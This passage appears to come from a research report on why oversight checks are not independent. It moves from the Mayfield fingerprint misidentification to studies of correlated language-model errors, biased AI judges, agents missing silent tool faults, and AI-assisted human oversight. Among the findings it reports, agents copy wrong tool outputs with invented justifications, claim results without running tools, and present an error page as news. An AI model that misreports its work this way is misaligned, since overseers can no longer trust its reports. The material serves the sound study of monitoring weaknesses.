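Checks can also be correlated because one influences another. Dror describes two ways this happens in criminal cases. In one, called a bias cascade, the same information influences several stages. For example, the police may tell a crime scene investigator that a death was a homicide when it was really a suicide. The investigator may then fail to collect evidence of suicide. If the pathologist hears the same thing before the autopsy, it may affect the autopsy too. The two experts would then seem to confirm the police theory, although both had started from it.

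In a bias snowball, the influence grows because each stage adds its own result. A DNA examiner who knows that an eyewitness has identified the suspect may interpret an ambiguous sample as including the suspect's DNA. A fingerprint examiner then hears about both the identification and the DNA result. Later stages can also influence earlier ones, as when prosecutors press an examiner to reconsider a report. A snowball is probably harder to undo than a cascade, because if the eyewitness later withdraws the identification, the DNA report still reflects it and may not mention it.

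A court may then count the same evidence twice. *The Bias Snowball and the Bias Cascade Effects*, an earlier letter by Dror, Morgan and colleagues, gives the example of an examiner who compares a bite mark with a suspect's teeth, knowing that DNA from the bite matches the suspect. Suppose the DNA has a likelihood ratio of 100 and the marks alone would have a ratio of 2. Together they should multiply the odds that the suspect made the bite by 200. But if knowing about the DNA leads the examiner to report a strong match, with a likelihood ratio of 50, a jury that treats the two findings as independent will multiply the odds by 5,000.

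The examiner may well be right about who made the mark, since DNA is usually good evidence. But it is a mistake to treat the examiner's opinion as independent of the DNA. Analysts made the same mistake when they treated Curveball's repeated reports as independent of each other.

Both papers rely mainly on examples and do not measure how often any of this changes a verdict. The opportunity seems common, though. Dror cites 2019 research in which more than 40% of formal requests for fingerprint examinations included information about the suspect's criminal history, which has no bearing on whether two prints match.

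### The search that found Brandon Mayfield

In 2004 the FBI wrongly identified a fingerprint from the Madrid train bombings as belonging to Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. The bombs killed about 200 people on 11 March. Spanish police found a bag of detonators in a stolen van, recovered two usable prints from the bag and sent images of them to the FBI through Interpol. The US Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General interviewed about 70 people, and its 2006 report describes what happened next.

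Terry Green, an FBI examiner, marked seven features on one of the prints, places where a ridge ended or split in two. He then searched databases containing the prints of more than 47 million people. The program returned 20 candidates from the file of criminal arrests. Mayfield, whom police had arrested as a teenager, was fourth. The man who had left the print, an Algerian named Ouhnane Daoud, was not in the database, so every candidate was wrong.

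The program had worked as intended, but it and the examiner both looked for a similar arrangement of ridge features, so the wrong prints it ranked highest were also the ones most likely to mislead a person. The size of the database increased the risk. Forty-seven million people have about 470 million fingers, so if only one finger in 100 million resembled the Madrid print closely enough to mislead an expert, the database would contain four or five of them.

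The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's chapter *Assessment of the Causes of the Fingerprint Misidentification* quotes an expert who had spent 14 years on a board that investigated wrong identifications. He had seen 25 to 30, and all but one began with a computer search. This suggests that a match from a search needs more scrutiny than a match with someone the police already suspected for other reasons. It does not give an error rate, because nobody counted how many correct identifications also began with a search.

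### From one match to three expert opinions

On 16 March Green concluded that the print was Mayfield's and stopped comparing the other candidates. He later charted 15 points of agreement. Ten were real features of the Madrid print that fitted both Mayfield's finger and Daoud's, an extremely unusual coincidence. The other five were not on Daoud's finger, and Green had apparently seen them in blurred parts of the Madrid print only after looking at Mayfield's. He had also changed his reading of five of the seven features he had marked before the search, and four of those five original readings were correct.

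This was a kind of double counting by one person. Mayfield's print influenced what Green saw in the Madrid print, and Green then treated the resemblance between them as evidence. The extra points also removed a safeguard, because the laboratory required a supervisor's written approval for any identification based on fewer than 12 points, and Green had 15. Losing that safeguard probably made no difference, because the supervisor would likely have been Michael Wieners, the unit head, who agreed with the match anyway.

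John Massey, a retired examiner with 35 years of experience, then verified the identification, knowing that Green had declared a match. Wieners reviewed both men's results and agreed, but did not do a complete examination himself. In its affidavit, the FBI nevertheless told a judge that both Massey and Wieners had verified a "100% identification". The judge would reasonably have counted three expert opinions, although Massey and Wieners both knew Green's conclusion before they gave their own.

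Two other examiners had looked at the prints informally, and both noticed differences. One decided the comparison was too difficult to finish in the time he had. The other thought he might have mentioned some concerns to Green in passing. The affidavit's account of the identification mentions neither examiner.

### How the fingerprint came to support itself

The FBI watched Mayfield around the clock and secretly searched his home and office. Agents found nothing that linked him specifically to the bombings, and no record that he had travelled abroad. This should have counted against the match, but the affidavit suggested that Mayfield might have travelled under a false name, and cited the "likelihood of false travel documents" as a reason to think he might flee.

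One supervisor said that this phrase was based on the search of Mayfield's home, but the Office of the Inspector General determined that it was drafted before the search. The witnesses the Office questioned could identify no evidence of false documents other than the fingerprint. The fingerprint was therefore both the evidence linking Mayfield to the bombing and the reason for dismissing evidence that he was not involved.

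Agents also learned that Mayfield was a Muslim, had represented a convicted terrorist in a child custody dispute and had contacts with suspected terrorists. The laboratory knew none of this when it made the identification, but it did by 13 April, when the Spanish police reported that their own comparison was "negativo". Wieners later admitted that the laboratory might have been more sceptical if the suspect had been someone like the "Maytag Repairman", a harmless character from American advertising. This is close to Dror's snowball, because the fingerprint led to the investigation, and the investigation's findings then made the laboratory less willing to doubt the fingerprint.

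Two days after the Spanish report, the laboratory said it was "absolutely confident", but it had not asked the Spanish examiners for their reasons. Wieners flew to Madrid on 21 April to explain the match, and the Spanish examiners agreed to look again. The FBI arrested Mayfield as a material witness on 6 May, after reporters began asking about an American suspect. According to the affidavit, the FBI believed the Spanish police were satisfied after the meeting in Madrid.

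On 19 May, Kenneth Moses, a court-appointed independent expert, agreed with the FBI. The same day, the Spanish police announced that the print was Daoud's. The court released Mayfield the next day, and the FBI withdrew its identification on 24 May.

### Whether knowing the answer caused the later mistakes

Some members of an international panel that the FBI convened after the error thought that knowing Green's conclusion had "tainted" the later examinations. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General did not find enough evidence to conclude this. Massey declined to be interviewed and left no notes, but he seems to have taken some care, since he waited for Mayfield's original inked prints before deciding. Wieners admitted that respect for his two colleagues had biased his review, but his review was not a formal part of the verification.

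The report also gave weight to Moses's agreement, because an outsider had no reason to fear contradicting an FBI colleague. His agreement is good evidence that the error did not require pressure within the laboratory, but weaker evidence that knowing the FBI's conclusion did no harm, because Moses knew it too. He later said that after finding eight matching features, "my mind shifted toward agreement with the Bureau's identification". Part of the Madrid print did not fit Mayfield's finger at all, and Moses, like the FBI, attributed this to a separate touch.

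The two prints were also unusually alike, so examiners who knew nothing about Green's conclusion might have made the same mistake. We can't tell from this case whether the mistake came from knowing his conclusion or from the similarity of the prints. Knowing an answer doesn't force people to agree with it, since the Spanish examiners knew the FBI's answer and still rejected it.

The laboratory's record is more suggestive than this one case. Wieners had headed the unit since 2001 and had never had to settle a disagreement between an examiner and a verifier, although the unit had completed thousands of identifications. The first examiners may have been very careful because they knew their work would be checked, but the verifiers may also have been missing errors.

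At least one court has since refused to treat such a check as support. Dror reports that in April 2024 a judge in Multnomah County, Oregon, barred prosecutors from telling the jury that a second examiner had verified a firearms comparison. The second examiner had learned the first one's conclusion before verifying it.

### Whether AI models make the same mistakes

Hiding one AI model's answer from another is easy and prevents a cascade, but two models with similar weaknesses can still miss the same errors. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) set out to measure this in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*.

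They could not simply count how often two models agree, because accurate models agree often just by being right. They started from an existing measure called error consistency, which compares the observed agreement with the agreement that two independent models of the same accuracy would reach:

(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

With a correlation of 0.5, the two reviewers from earlier both miss the same 12% of the errors and both catch the same 72%, so they agree on 84%. Independent reviewers would agree on 4% + 64%, or 68%. Error consistency is therefore (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or 0.5. For any two equally accurate checkers, it equals the correlation in the joint-miss formula.

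Goel and colleagues' own measure, CAPA, keeps this structure but counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and accounts for the probability each model assigns to each possible answer. A CAPA of 0 means two models agree no more than independent ones would, and higher values mean their mistakes are more alike.

They applied it to 130 models that had answered two large sets of multiple-choice questions. To keep closely related models from distorting the result, they compared each model only with models of similar accuracy from other developers. More capable models made more similar mistakes. The trend was stronger in models trained to follow instructions, and question difficulty seemed to explain little of it.

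Errors in the official answers could be a harmless cause of part of the trend. If the official answer to a question is wrong, capable models will tend to give the same correct answer, and the researchers will record it as a shared mistake. This matters more as models improve, because they share fewer real mistakes.

### Judges that favour similar models

Earlier research had found that language models tend to favour their own answers when grading, so many evaluators use a different model as the judge. Goel and colleagues tested whether this solves the problem. They had nine models judge other models' written answers to thousands of questions, without seeing the correct answers. They measured how similar each judge was to each model it graded by comparing the two models' answers to multiple-choice versions of the same questions.

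All nine judges gave higher scores to models more like themselves. For example, a large Qwen model judged a smaller Qwen model right 71% of the time and a Llama model right 67% of the time. On the multiple-choice versions, the Llama model had scored 51% and the smaller Qwen model 41%.

Models similar to the judge might deserve higher scores if they are also more accurate, so the researchers controlled for accuracy. The correlation between similarity and score then ranged from 0.35 to 0.65 and remained statistically significant for every judge. The association was stronger for small judges. The study does not show that similarity causes the higher scores. Testing that would require a way to make a model less similar to the judge without making it worse.

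A shared mistake can produce this pattern on its own, even if the judge has no preference for a familiar style, because the judge will mark another model's answer as correct when it contains the same mistake. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, illustrate this by using one model's answers as the answer key for others. Less accurate models looked better than they were, because any wrong answer they shared with the key counted as correct. The scores also understated how good more accurate models were, since their right answers were marked wrong wherever the key was mistaken.

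Kim and colleagues compared models on two public leaderboards, HuggingFace (349 models) and Helm (71 models). When two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time on HuggingFace and 60% on Helm. Choosing at random among the wrong answers would have produced 13% and 33%. Unrelated models might also agree more often than that, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. Whatever the cause, an overseer who takes agreement as confirmation can mistake a shared error for a correct answer.

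These percentages measure how often two models agree when both are wrong, not how often both are wrong on the same question, so they cannot be used directly in the joint-miss formula.

### Whether a different vendor restores independence

An overseer might propose a checker from a different company. Kim and colleagues estimated how much various shared traits add to the rate at which two models give the same wrong answer, holding the other traits constant. The last row of the table compares two models of average accuracy with two that are each one standard deviation more accurate.

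| | HuggingFace | Helm |
|---|---|---|
| Same company | +6.6 points | +2.2 points |
| Same base architecture | +7.6 points | No data |
| Both models more accurate | +5.0 points | +13.5 points |

Changing vendors therefore helps, but how much depends on the models. On HuggingFace, using a model from a different company with a different architecture would make more difference than the gap in accuracy. On Helm, two average models from different companies would still give the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with about 62% for two from the same company. Accuracy mattered much more there, so an overseer who picks the best model from each of two vendors is likely to pick the models whose mistakes are most alike.

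Using models from two vendors sometimes gives an overseer nearly the same check twice. On Helm, one model from Google and one from a company called Writer were both wrong on about 22% of the questions, and they gave the same wrong answer on more than 99% of those. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two models.

A hiring simulation in the same study shows how little using more models may add. Each of up to 20 firms used a randomly chosen model to rank job applicants and interviewed the top quarter. If the rankings had been independent, only about 0.3% of applicants would have got no interview from any of 20 firms. With the models' actual rankings, about 20% got none. Some of these applicants were probably unsuitable, so the 20% is not an error rate, but the gap shows that language models' judgments can be far from independent.

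There is also evidence that differences between models are useful. Goel and colleagues trained stronger models on answers from weaker ones and found that the stronger models improved more on tasks where the two had differed more before training. The weaker models' answers apparently contained information that the stronger models lacked. The experiment tested training rather than checking, but a checker also has to have information that the system it checks lacks.

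Neither study isolates the effect of training data, so the idea that different data would make models' mistakes independent is still an assumption. Both studies date from the first half of 2025 and cover none of the leading models of late 2026. If mistakes have continued to overlap more as models become more capable, today's best models may share even more of them, but these results cannot show whether that has happened. Both studies also rely largely on multiple-choice questions with known answers, and two models that choose the same wrong answer to such a question might still notice different things in a long transcript.

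The studies also compare language models only with one another, so they do not test whether a different method would be more independent. It probably often would be, because a fixed rule or a count of records fails for different reasons than a language model does. But two methods can still share an input, such as an incomplete archive. METR's investigators discovered their missing transcripts through the agents' messages to one another, and the Spanish police corrected the Mayfield error with another man's fingerprints. The earlier checks had not used either source of evidence.

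## How AI agents handle tools that return wrong answers

An overseer who cannot read 10,000 transcripts may ask an AI assistant to investigate them. The assistant uses tools to search the archive, run scripts that count events, and open files. It sees each result before any person does, and it may have the last good chance to catch a silent error, because the reviewer usually receives the assistant's summary without the results behind it.

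Researchers study how agents handle tool errors by fault injection, which means making a tool fail on purpose. A program between the agent and its tools replaces a correct result with an error message or a wrong value. Because the researchers know where the error is, they can see what the agent does with it.

### A broken calculator

In *Tools Fail*, Sun, Min and colleagues (2024) gave five language models 300 arithmetic problems, such as 9 × (20 + 7), along with a calculator's answer to each. In one version, the calculator's answers were right. In another, the researchers had replaced a digit, added or removed digits, or flipped the sign, so the answer to (2 + 3) × 5 might appear as 21, 205 or −25. The table shows how many problems the models got right.

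| Model | No calculator | Working calculator | Broken calculator | Broken calculator and a warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 85% | 99% | 23% | 53% |
| GPT-4 | 90% | 98% | 76% | 82% |
| Command-R | 63% | 86% | 16% | 14% |
| Command-R+ | 77% | 94% | 57% | 76% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 90% | 98% | 84% | 90% |

All five models did worse with a broken calculator than with none. They often copied the wrong result and made up a justification for it. The prompts may explain part of the drop, since each model's score without a calculator is its best from three ways of prompting, which included worked examples.

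The warning told the model that the tool "can sometimes give incorrect answers" and asked it to verify the output. The warning helped GPT-3.5 and Command-R+ a lot but did not help Command-R. It helped GPT-3.5 even more when the model also had to reason step by step, raising its score from 46% to 81%.

The models did better when they only had to accept or reject the calculator's answer. Without a warning, GPT-3.5 judged 79% of answers correctly on a set where half the calculator's answers were right. A model may therefore be able to recognise a wrong result and still use it when its task is something else. In this test, warnings made the smaller models reject many correct answers too.

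The models were more likely to reject an answer whose digits looked very different from the right ones than an answer that was numerically far off. They were also much worse at spotting errors in answers above a million. An overseer who uses a model to check counts could therefore miss a large error, because one wrong leading digit can change a figure greatly but leave it looking almost the same.

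These models are long out of date, and a current model would do the arithmetic easily. The experiment still clearly shows that a model can defer to a tool even when it could get the right answer itself.

### Error messages and wrong values in longer tasks

*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, October 2026) reports a fuller experiment of 1,920 trials, in which six models worked through 24 tasks in simulated settings, including a file system, a share-trading account and a travel booking service. A typical task had five user requests. One fifth of the trials had no fault. In the others, the software was set to produce one fault, usually early in the task, and later calls worked normally.

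In the three loud faults, the tool timed out, disappeared, or rejected the call as if someone had renamed one of its parameters. In the fourth, silent fault, the call succeeded but the tool returned a wrong value in the right format, such as a number that was 20% to 60% off or a list that was missing an item.

An AI judge then decided whether the agent had treated the result as a problem. The judge saw the call, the result and what the agent said next, but was not told whether the trial contained a fault. Kraishan excluded trials in which the agent never called the affected tool, since the fault could not occur in them.

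| Fault | Agent treated the result as a problem | Task ended as in a fault-free run |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.8% | 63.3% |
| Timeout | 91.6% | 59.6% |
| Missing tool | 91.2% | 39.9% |
| Renamed parameter | 91.2% | 59.2% |
| Wrong value | 58.8% | 60.4% |

Overall, agents treated loud faults as a problem in 91.3% of trials and silent faults in 58.8%. They noticed the three kinds of loud fault at almost the same rate, even though these call for quite different responses, such as trying again or finding another tool. Kraishan concludes that agents respond more to the error message than to the content a tool returns.

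The 58.8% is less impressive than it looks, because agents also reported a problem in 26.8% of trials where the call had succeeded and nothing was wrong. They would probably have made some of the same unfounded reports in the trials with a wrong value. If so, the wrong value itself prompted a report in only about 44% of the trials that would otherwise have had none:

(58.8 − 26.8) / (100 − 26.8) = 0.44

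When an agent raises no concern, an overseer has only weak evidence that the tool's result is right. Agents raised none in 73.2% of trials with a correct result and 41.2% of trials with a wrong value, a likelihood ratio of about 1.8 in favour of the result being right. If the odds that a result was right were 10 to 1 beforehand, the lack of a concern would raise them only to about 18 to 1.

The last column of the table shows how often the simulated environment ended in the same state as in a fault-free run by the same model. Two fault-free runs matched only 63.3% of the time, so by this measure only a missing tool clearly did harm. But Kraishan points out that a wrong value may change what an agent reports without changing what it does. That might be harmless in a travel booking, but it matters in an investigation, where the assistant's job is to report.

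### Reasoning models and an instruction to check

Three of Kraishan's models were reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought, and each had a non-reasoning counterpart from the same family. The reasoning models treated faults as a problem 9.3 percentage points less often than their counterparts, but changed their next action 10.4 points more often. The two groups recovered about equally often.

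The evidence for this is uneven. The gap in noticing was 16.6 points for the Qwen models, 6.2 for Claude and 4.0 for DeepSeek. The DeepSeek difference could have been chance, and the Claude difference disappeared in one version of the analysis. Also, if the judge saw only a model's message, a doubt expressed only in its reasoning would count as a miss. The experiment gives no reason to choose a reasoning model for its caution about tools, but three pairs are too few to show that such models are generally worse.

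In 480 of the 1,920 trials, Kraishan told the two Claude models to check briefly after every call whether the result was what they expected. They noticed 59.6% of silent faults with this instruction and 60.6% without it.

The results have other limits. The 24 tasks come from a single benchmark, and the models, such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3, were not among the leading ones of late 2026. The AI judge agreed with a person on 86% of the 92 trials that both had coded (kappa 0.69, which corrects for chance agreement). Random coding mistakes are very unlikely to have produced a 32-point gap, but the judge may have recognised reactions to error messages more reliably than doubts about numbers. Some of the wrong values may also have been impossible to spot. An agent can detect that a fuel level is higher than the tank's capacity, but it may have no way to tell that a share price is 20%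 too high.

### Why a warning helped in one experiment and not the other

Kraishan suggests that judging a single result on request, as Sun and colleagues' models did, is easier than noticing a problem in the middle of a long task. Neither study tested this, and results from the ToolMaze benchmark suggest that it is at most part of the explanation.

In *When Tools Fail*, Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026) built ToolMaze from 400 tasks that take 5 to 15 tool calls each. They deliberately made the silent faults obvious, such as a negative price, a record updated before it was created, or a count of ten items above an empty list. The table shows how many tasks four of the nine models completed when the fault was temporary and calling the tool again would have solved the problem.

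| Model | No fault | Loud fault | Loud fault and a warning | Silent fault | Silent fault and a warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77.00% | 49.00% | 75.50% | 5.75% | 27.75% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71.25% | 59.75% | 65.25% | 6.75% | 43.25% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 69.75% | 68.00% | 71.25% | 12.00% | 25.50% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 56.50% | 36.50% | 44.25% | 9.50% | 9.25% |

Even the best models nearly always failed after a silent tool error that a careful reader would have spotted, if they had no warning. Gemini 3.1 Pro completed more than six times as many of these long tasks when it was warned as when it wasn't. A warning can therefore help at least some models in the middle of a plan.

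The warnings were also quite different. Zhu and colleagues told agents that tools might return unexpected data, and instructed them to check for missing fields and unreasonable values and to stop and report a step they could not complete. Kraishan added only a request for a brief check. This may have added little, because Kraishan's standard prompt already mentioned that a tool might behave unexpectedly.

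Another possible reason is that a warning helps only if the agent has something to compare the result with. A model can redo a sum or recognize that a negative price is wrong, but it often has no way to check a plausible number. This explanation seems the most likely, but it and the explanations based on wording are all conjectures. Testing them would require giving the same models the same faults and varying only the warning.

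ToolMaze also included GPT-5.5, and its newest models are more recent than those that Kraishan or Sun and colleagues tested, though developers have since released more capable ones. Among its six open-weight models, a tenfold increase in size was associated with a 17.9-point increase in success on fault-free tasks but only a 4.9-point increase in recovery from faults. But the warning tended to help the strongest models most. Newer models may therefore be much better at catching silent errors when told what to look for, but only a little better otherwise.

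### Telling the agent what it could do instead

The ToolMaze warning may have worked partly by telling agents how to respond to faults, since an agent can notice a fault without correcting it. In one of Zhu and colleagues' examples, a model recognised that a result was corrupt but went on to the next step.

*Outcome Monitors* (Panthi and Abdelfattah, 2026) tested a program that checks tool results for the agent. The program learns rules from normal runs, such as that a certain price is always positive. When a result breaks a rule, the program leaves the result in place and attaches a note that names the rule and lists other tools to try, which the agent can ignore.

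On 80 of ToolMaze's harder tasks with silent faults, the notes raised completion from 10.9% to 28.1% across four models, which already had a prompt telling them to inspect unexpected results. Letting two DeepSeek models reason at length instead of giving them the notes did not raise completion, which stayed at 27 of 160 tasks.

In a separate test, the gain disappeared when the researchers removed the list of other tools, and restoring the list raised completion by 11.4 points. The list apparently helped agents more than naming the broken rule did. Naming the rule made no clear difference, although the test could have missed a moderate effect.

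The program can only catch errors that break one of its rules. The researchers tested it on faults based on real incidents, written by someone who had not seen the kinds of rules it used, and it caught about 46% of them. In the run with one of the two models, it caught 25 of 30 errors in structured values such as numbers, but only 6 of 27 in plausible text. Transcripts and summaries are mostly text, so an overseer should probably expect a detection rate closer to the one for text.

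### What other benchmarks measure

Some benchmarks with similar names test something else, so a good score on them is weak evidence that an agent would catch a silent error.

*ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2026) found that agents completed 97.5% of tasks when tools sometimes returned partial data, and 93.75% when tools sometimes refused a call because the agent had made too many. Each figure comes from 80 runs, so the difference is only three runs, which is weak evidence that loud faults, such as refused calls, do more harm than silent ones. Gupta also scored the final state of a booking or an order, which may be correct even if the agent misread something along the way. The models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, were old by 2026.

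PALADIN, which trains agents on failed tool calls, is the most encouraging of these projects. According to Kraishan, the trained agents recovered from 89.86% of failed calls, compared with 23.75% for untrained agents. The failures were errors in executing a call, so the result shows that training can improve how agents respond to a failure, but not that it helps them notice a wrong value.

*ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) includes 750 tasks that reward models for trusting a tool rather than doubting it. In these tasks, the tool returns a value that contradicts what the model probably remembers, and the model passes if it uses the tool's value. The best of 19 models, Grok-4.3, did so 86.33% of the time. Most failures occurred because the model didn't call the tool. Seventeen of the 19 models called the tool and then ignored its result in fewer than 6% of tasks.

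Soni's test makes sense for values such as a current share price, where a tool is usually a better source than a model's memory. But an agent that rejected a surprising value from a broken tool would fail the test. Training agents only to do well on such tests might make them more likely to accept silent errors.

*ToolRobustBench* (2026), a broader benchmark, supports the main finding. It reports that, across 15,456 test cases, agents that did well under normal conditions did much worse when something went wrong, especially when the researchers had altered the tools' output.

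### How an early error spreads

*Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) measured how often a single early mistake ruins the final answer. Before an agent's first tool call reached the tool, Gurram changed one detail to something wrong but valid, such as replacing London with Manchester, so the tool worked correctly on the wrong input. Gurram then compared each altered run with an unaltered run of the same task by the same model.

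Across 1,085 pairs of runs, the share of correct final answers fell from 47.6% to 25.5%. In runs where the altered call went through without an error message, the drop was about twice as large, at 44.7 points. Gurram's scoring requires the agent to have made the correct call at some point, so these figures largely reflect how rarely agents corrected the mistake.

Three AI models that graded the same answers detected little of the damage, with an estimated effect of only 2.5 points. They had a description of each task, such as "Weather analysis for Mumbai", but not the right answer, so a fluent report with the wrong figures could pass.

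People with the same descriptions had similar trouble. Three annotators agreed closely with one another, but their majority verdict differed from an automatic check in 18 cases. The simulator's records supported the automatic check in 16 of these and the annotators in none. In eight of the 18, the agent had described a plausible result without running any tool. The annotators' agreement was poor evidence that they were right, because they all lacked the same information.

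Some models reported results without running a tool in as many as 42.5% of runs, while others never did. This was largely due to a fault in the test software, which let a model write a tool call and a final answer in one message and then ended the run without making the call. An overseer who read only the answers would have had little reason to suspect that the tool had not run.

An agent can complete a task even when some of the steps behind it were unsound. Panthi and Abdelfattah tested agents with faults based on real incidents. Wrong values spread to later steps in roughly one in five of the runs where the researchers could track them, and about two thirds of these affected runs still passed.

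These experiments follow one agent at a time. In a chain of agents, each later agent may receive only the previous agent's report, which carries no error message even if the tool produced one. If agents respond mainly to error messages, later agents are probably less likely than the first to catch a mistake. If three agents in turn each had an independent 44% chance of noticing a wrong value, all three would miss it about 18% of the time. The real figure is likely to be higher, because the second and third agents would not see the tool's output and might miss the same kinds of errors as the first.

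*When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) describes a real case in which a language model turned an error message into a news report. Wu runs a personal assistant with about 40 scheduled jobs, several of which use language models. A logging fault saved a web error page among the material for a later job. The model in that job mistook the page for news, wrote an analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis" and sent it to Wu as a routine digest. There was no such crisis at the time, and the real break-in at Hugging Face came later. The error was explicit when it first occurred, but the model received it as ordinary text and wrote about it confidently.

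Wu documented 22 silent failures in this system over eight weeks, including four in which a model turned faulty material into a false report. They lasted between 13 hours and 60 days. A person reading the output caught about 70% of them, and the system's 4,286 automated tests caught almost none. This evidence comes from one system, described by its owner with help from an AI model. Wu also selected only failures that had gone unnoticed for a while, so automated tests were bound to look poor. Wu found that 67 checks meant to catch failures had been running empty commands for months without anyone noticing.

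## Experiments on people who judge AI with AI help

To study AI-assisted oversight, researchers give participants questions they can't answer well alone, an AI's answers, and some help in judging those answers. The researchers know the correct answers, often from experts, so they can measure how often participants reach them. The participants stand in for overseers who must judge work beyond their expertise.

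Forms of help include consultancy, in which a single AI adviser argues for one answer; debate, in which an adviser argues for each side; and critique, in which the person sees a critic's objections to an answer.

In many consultancy experiments, researchers tell the AI adviser which answer to defend, and that answer is wrong half the time, so a person who always believed the adviser would be right 50% of the time. In open consultancy, the adviser chooses which answer to defend, so a person who always believed it would be right as often as the adviser is. That accuracy is harder to improve on, and the setup is closer to how people use AI at work.

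### When judging beats accepting every answer

Suppose a model is right on a share a of questions. A person who sees its answers is right on a share q₁ of the questions the model gets right and q₀ of those it gets wrong. The person does better than someone who accepts every answer only if:

(1 − a) × q₀ > a × (1 − q₁)

The left side is the share of questions on which the person corrects the model, and the right side is the share on which the person replaces a right answer with a wrong one. If the model is right 75% of the time and the person corrects 40% of its mistakes, the person is more accurate than the model alone if they reject fewer than 13% of its right answers. If the model is right 95% of the time and the person corrects the same share of its mistakes, the limit is about 2%.

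A judge who accepts everything can therefore be hard to beat on average but never catches a mistake, so both overall accuracy and q₀ are worth knowing.

### Questioning a model that is right three times in four

Recchia and colleagues ran two experiments with open consultancy. In the first, 192 people recruited online each answered four two-choice questions, on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Participants gave a probability for each possible answer, discussed the question with GPT-3.5, and then gave a final probability. They knew that the model was usually right but sometimes wrong.

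The researchers tested the model on every question beforehand, then chose four questions for each participant so that the model had answered exactly three correctly. Half of the participants also read the model's arguments for both answers before the conversation, which amounts to a very short debate.

| Who answered | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People before any help | 55% |
| People who questioned the model | 69% |
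| People who also read arguments for both answers | 73% |
| The model alone | 75% |

The model helped people a lot, but those who only questioned it did worse than the model alone. Those who read both arguments did not do clearly worse than the model or clearly better than those who only questioned it.

When the model's original answer was wrong, participants were right in 72 of 192 cases (37.5%). Their overall accuracy of 71% implies that they were right about 82% of the time when the model was right, so they rejected about 103 right answers while correcting 72 wrong ones.

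Even the 72 corrections overstate how often people caught mistakes. The researchers read those conversations and found that in 20 of them, the model had switched to the right answer by itself. In another 12, the person had learned nothing useful, already knew the answer, broken the rules or apparently picked the right answer by accident. In the other 40, or 21% of the model's wrong answers, people caught the model contradicting itself or pieced the answer together from its replies. Looking for contradictions would probably fail against a model that was consistently wrong or good at deceiving.

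People who read both arguments were more accurate than the other group when the model was wrong, although the researchers had not planned that comparison. They also moved less towards the model's answer in general, which made their stated probabilities somewhat less accurate overall, because the model was usually right.

### Checking the answer online

In the second experiment, participants had more time and could research online. Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom to answer 48 similar questions over several weeks. For each question, participants read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, researched online for about 20 minutes, and gave a final probability. GPT-4 answered 36 of the 48 questions correctly. Half of the participants also received six research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer, such as what a particular Lojban word means.

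Participants with this guidance were right 73% of the time and those without it 74%, a difference that could have been chance. Anyone who accepted every answer would have scored 75%, so participants must have rejected right answers slightly more often than they corrected wrong ones. The guidance also made no clear difference to accuracy on the questions GPT-4 got wrong.

Ten other people did the research without seeing any AI answer. They also averaged 73%, but their scores varied much more. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 people in the main experiment, while two others scored only 50% and 58%. The AI's answers may have held the best researchers back. Ten people are too few to show this, but it is worth testing.

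Most worryingly, participants were on average more confident in GPT-4's answer after their research than before, even when it was wrong. Their confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones, so the research helped somewhat. But people who weighed the evidence correctly would, on average, have lost confidence in the wrong answers.

The participants' written explanations suggest a reason. Many took finding nothing that contradicted the AI as a sign that it was right. One wrote, "The only conclusion I could come to was that AI was correct." Finding no contradiction is strong evidence only if the search would probably have exposed a wrong answer. Suppose 20 minutes of research exposes 30% of wrong answers and never casts doubt on a right one. Finding nothing would then raise the odds that the AI is right from 3 to 1 to only about 4.3 to 1.

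Recchia and colleagues attribute the rise in confidence to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes. That is plausible, but sources that confuse non-experts could also raise confidence among people who had never seen the AI's answer. Ruling this out would take a much larger group working without AI.

The guidance may have failed because much of it was poor. GPT-4 had written both the answers and the research questions meant to help people find mistakes in them. For the 12 answers it got wrong, experts judged only 39% of the questions likely to lead a non-expert in the right direction, and 55% of those GPT-4 had marked as high priority.

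In the first wave of participants, people with guidance did slightly worse than people without it. In the second wave, where participants earned $15 for each correct answer, that difference disappeared, but confidence in wrong answers still rose.

The researchers write that their null results "say little regarding the promise of scalable oversight more broadly". They tested two simple kinds of help, but not longer debates, and used non-expert judges and questions with two possible answers. They planned the second experiment to detect an improvement of about 8 percentage points, so it could have missed a smaller one. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are also very old by now.

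### Why an earlier experiment looked better

The most encouraging early result came from a 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people who talked to a language model answered difficult questions better than the model alone or people working without it. Bowman and colleagues suggested that participants succeeded partly by cross-examining the model.

Recchia and colleagues checked the transcripts and found little sign of this for factual questions. In 399 attempts, people who answered correctly had sent an average of 4.5 messages, compared with 5.6 for those who answered incorrectly. Accuracy was highest when people sent no messages. People were also less likely to be right if they had restarted the conversation, one of the recommended ways to catch a model contradicting itself.

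Participants may simply have given their own answer when they knew it and accepted the model's when they didn't. Suppose a person knows the answers to 20 of 100 questions, and a model is right on 70% of any set. If the person accepts the model's answers to the other 80, they get 20 + 56 = 76 right without checking any of them, compared with 70 for the model alone. If a newer model got those 20 questions right by itself, this strategy would no longer improve on the model's score.

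The transcripts can't prove this, because harder questions probably lead to both longer conversations and more wrong answers, which could produce the same pattern. The pattern also did not appear in the other half of the experiment, where people had five minutes to answer questions about a long story. They could not have known those answers beforehand, so their gains must have come from something else.

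### Showing evidence or showing a verdict

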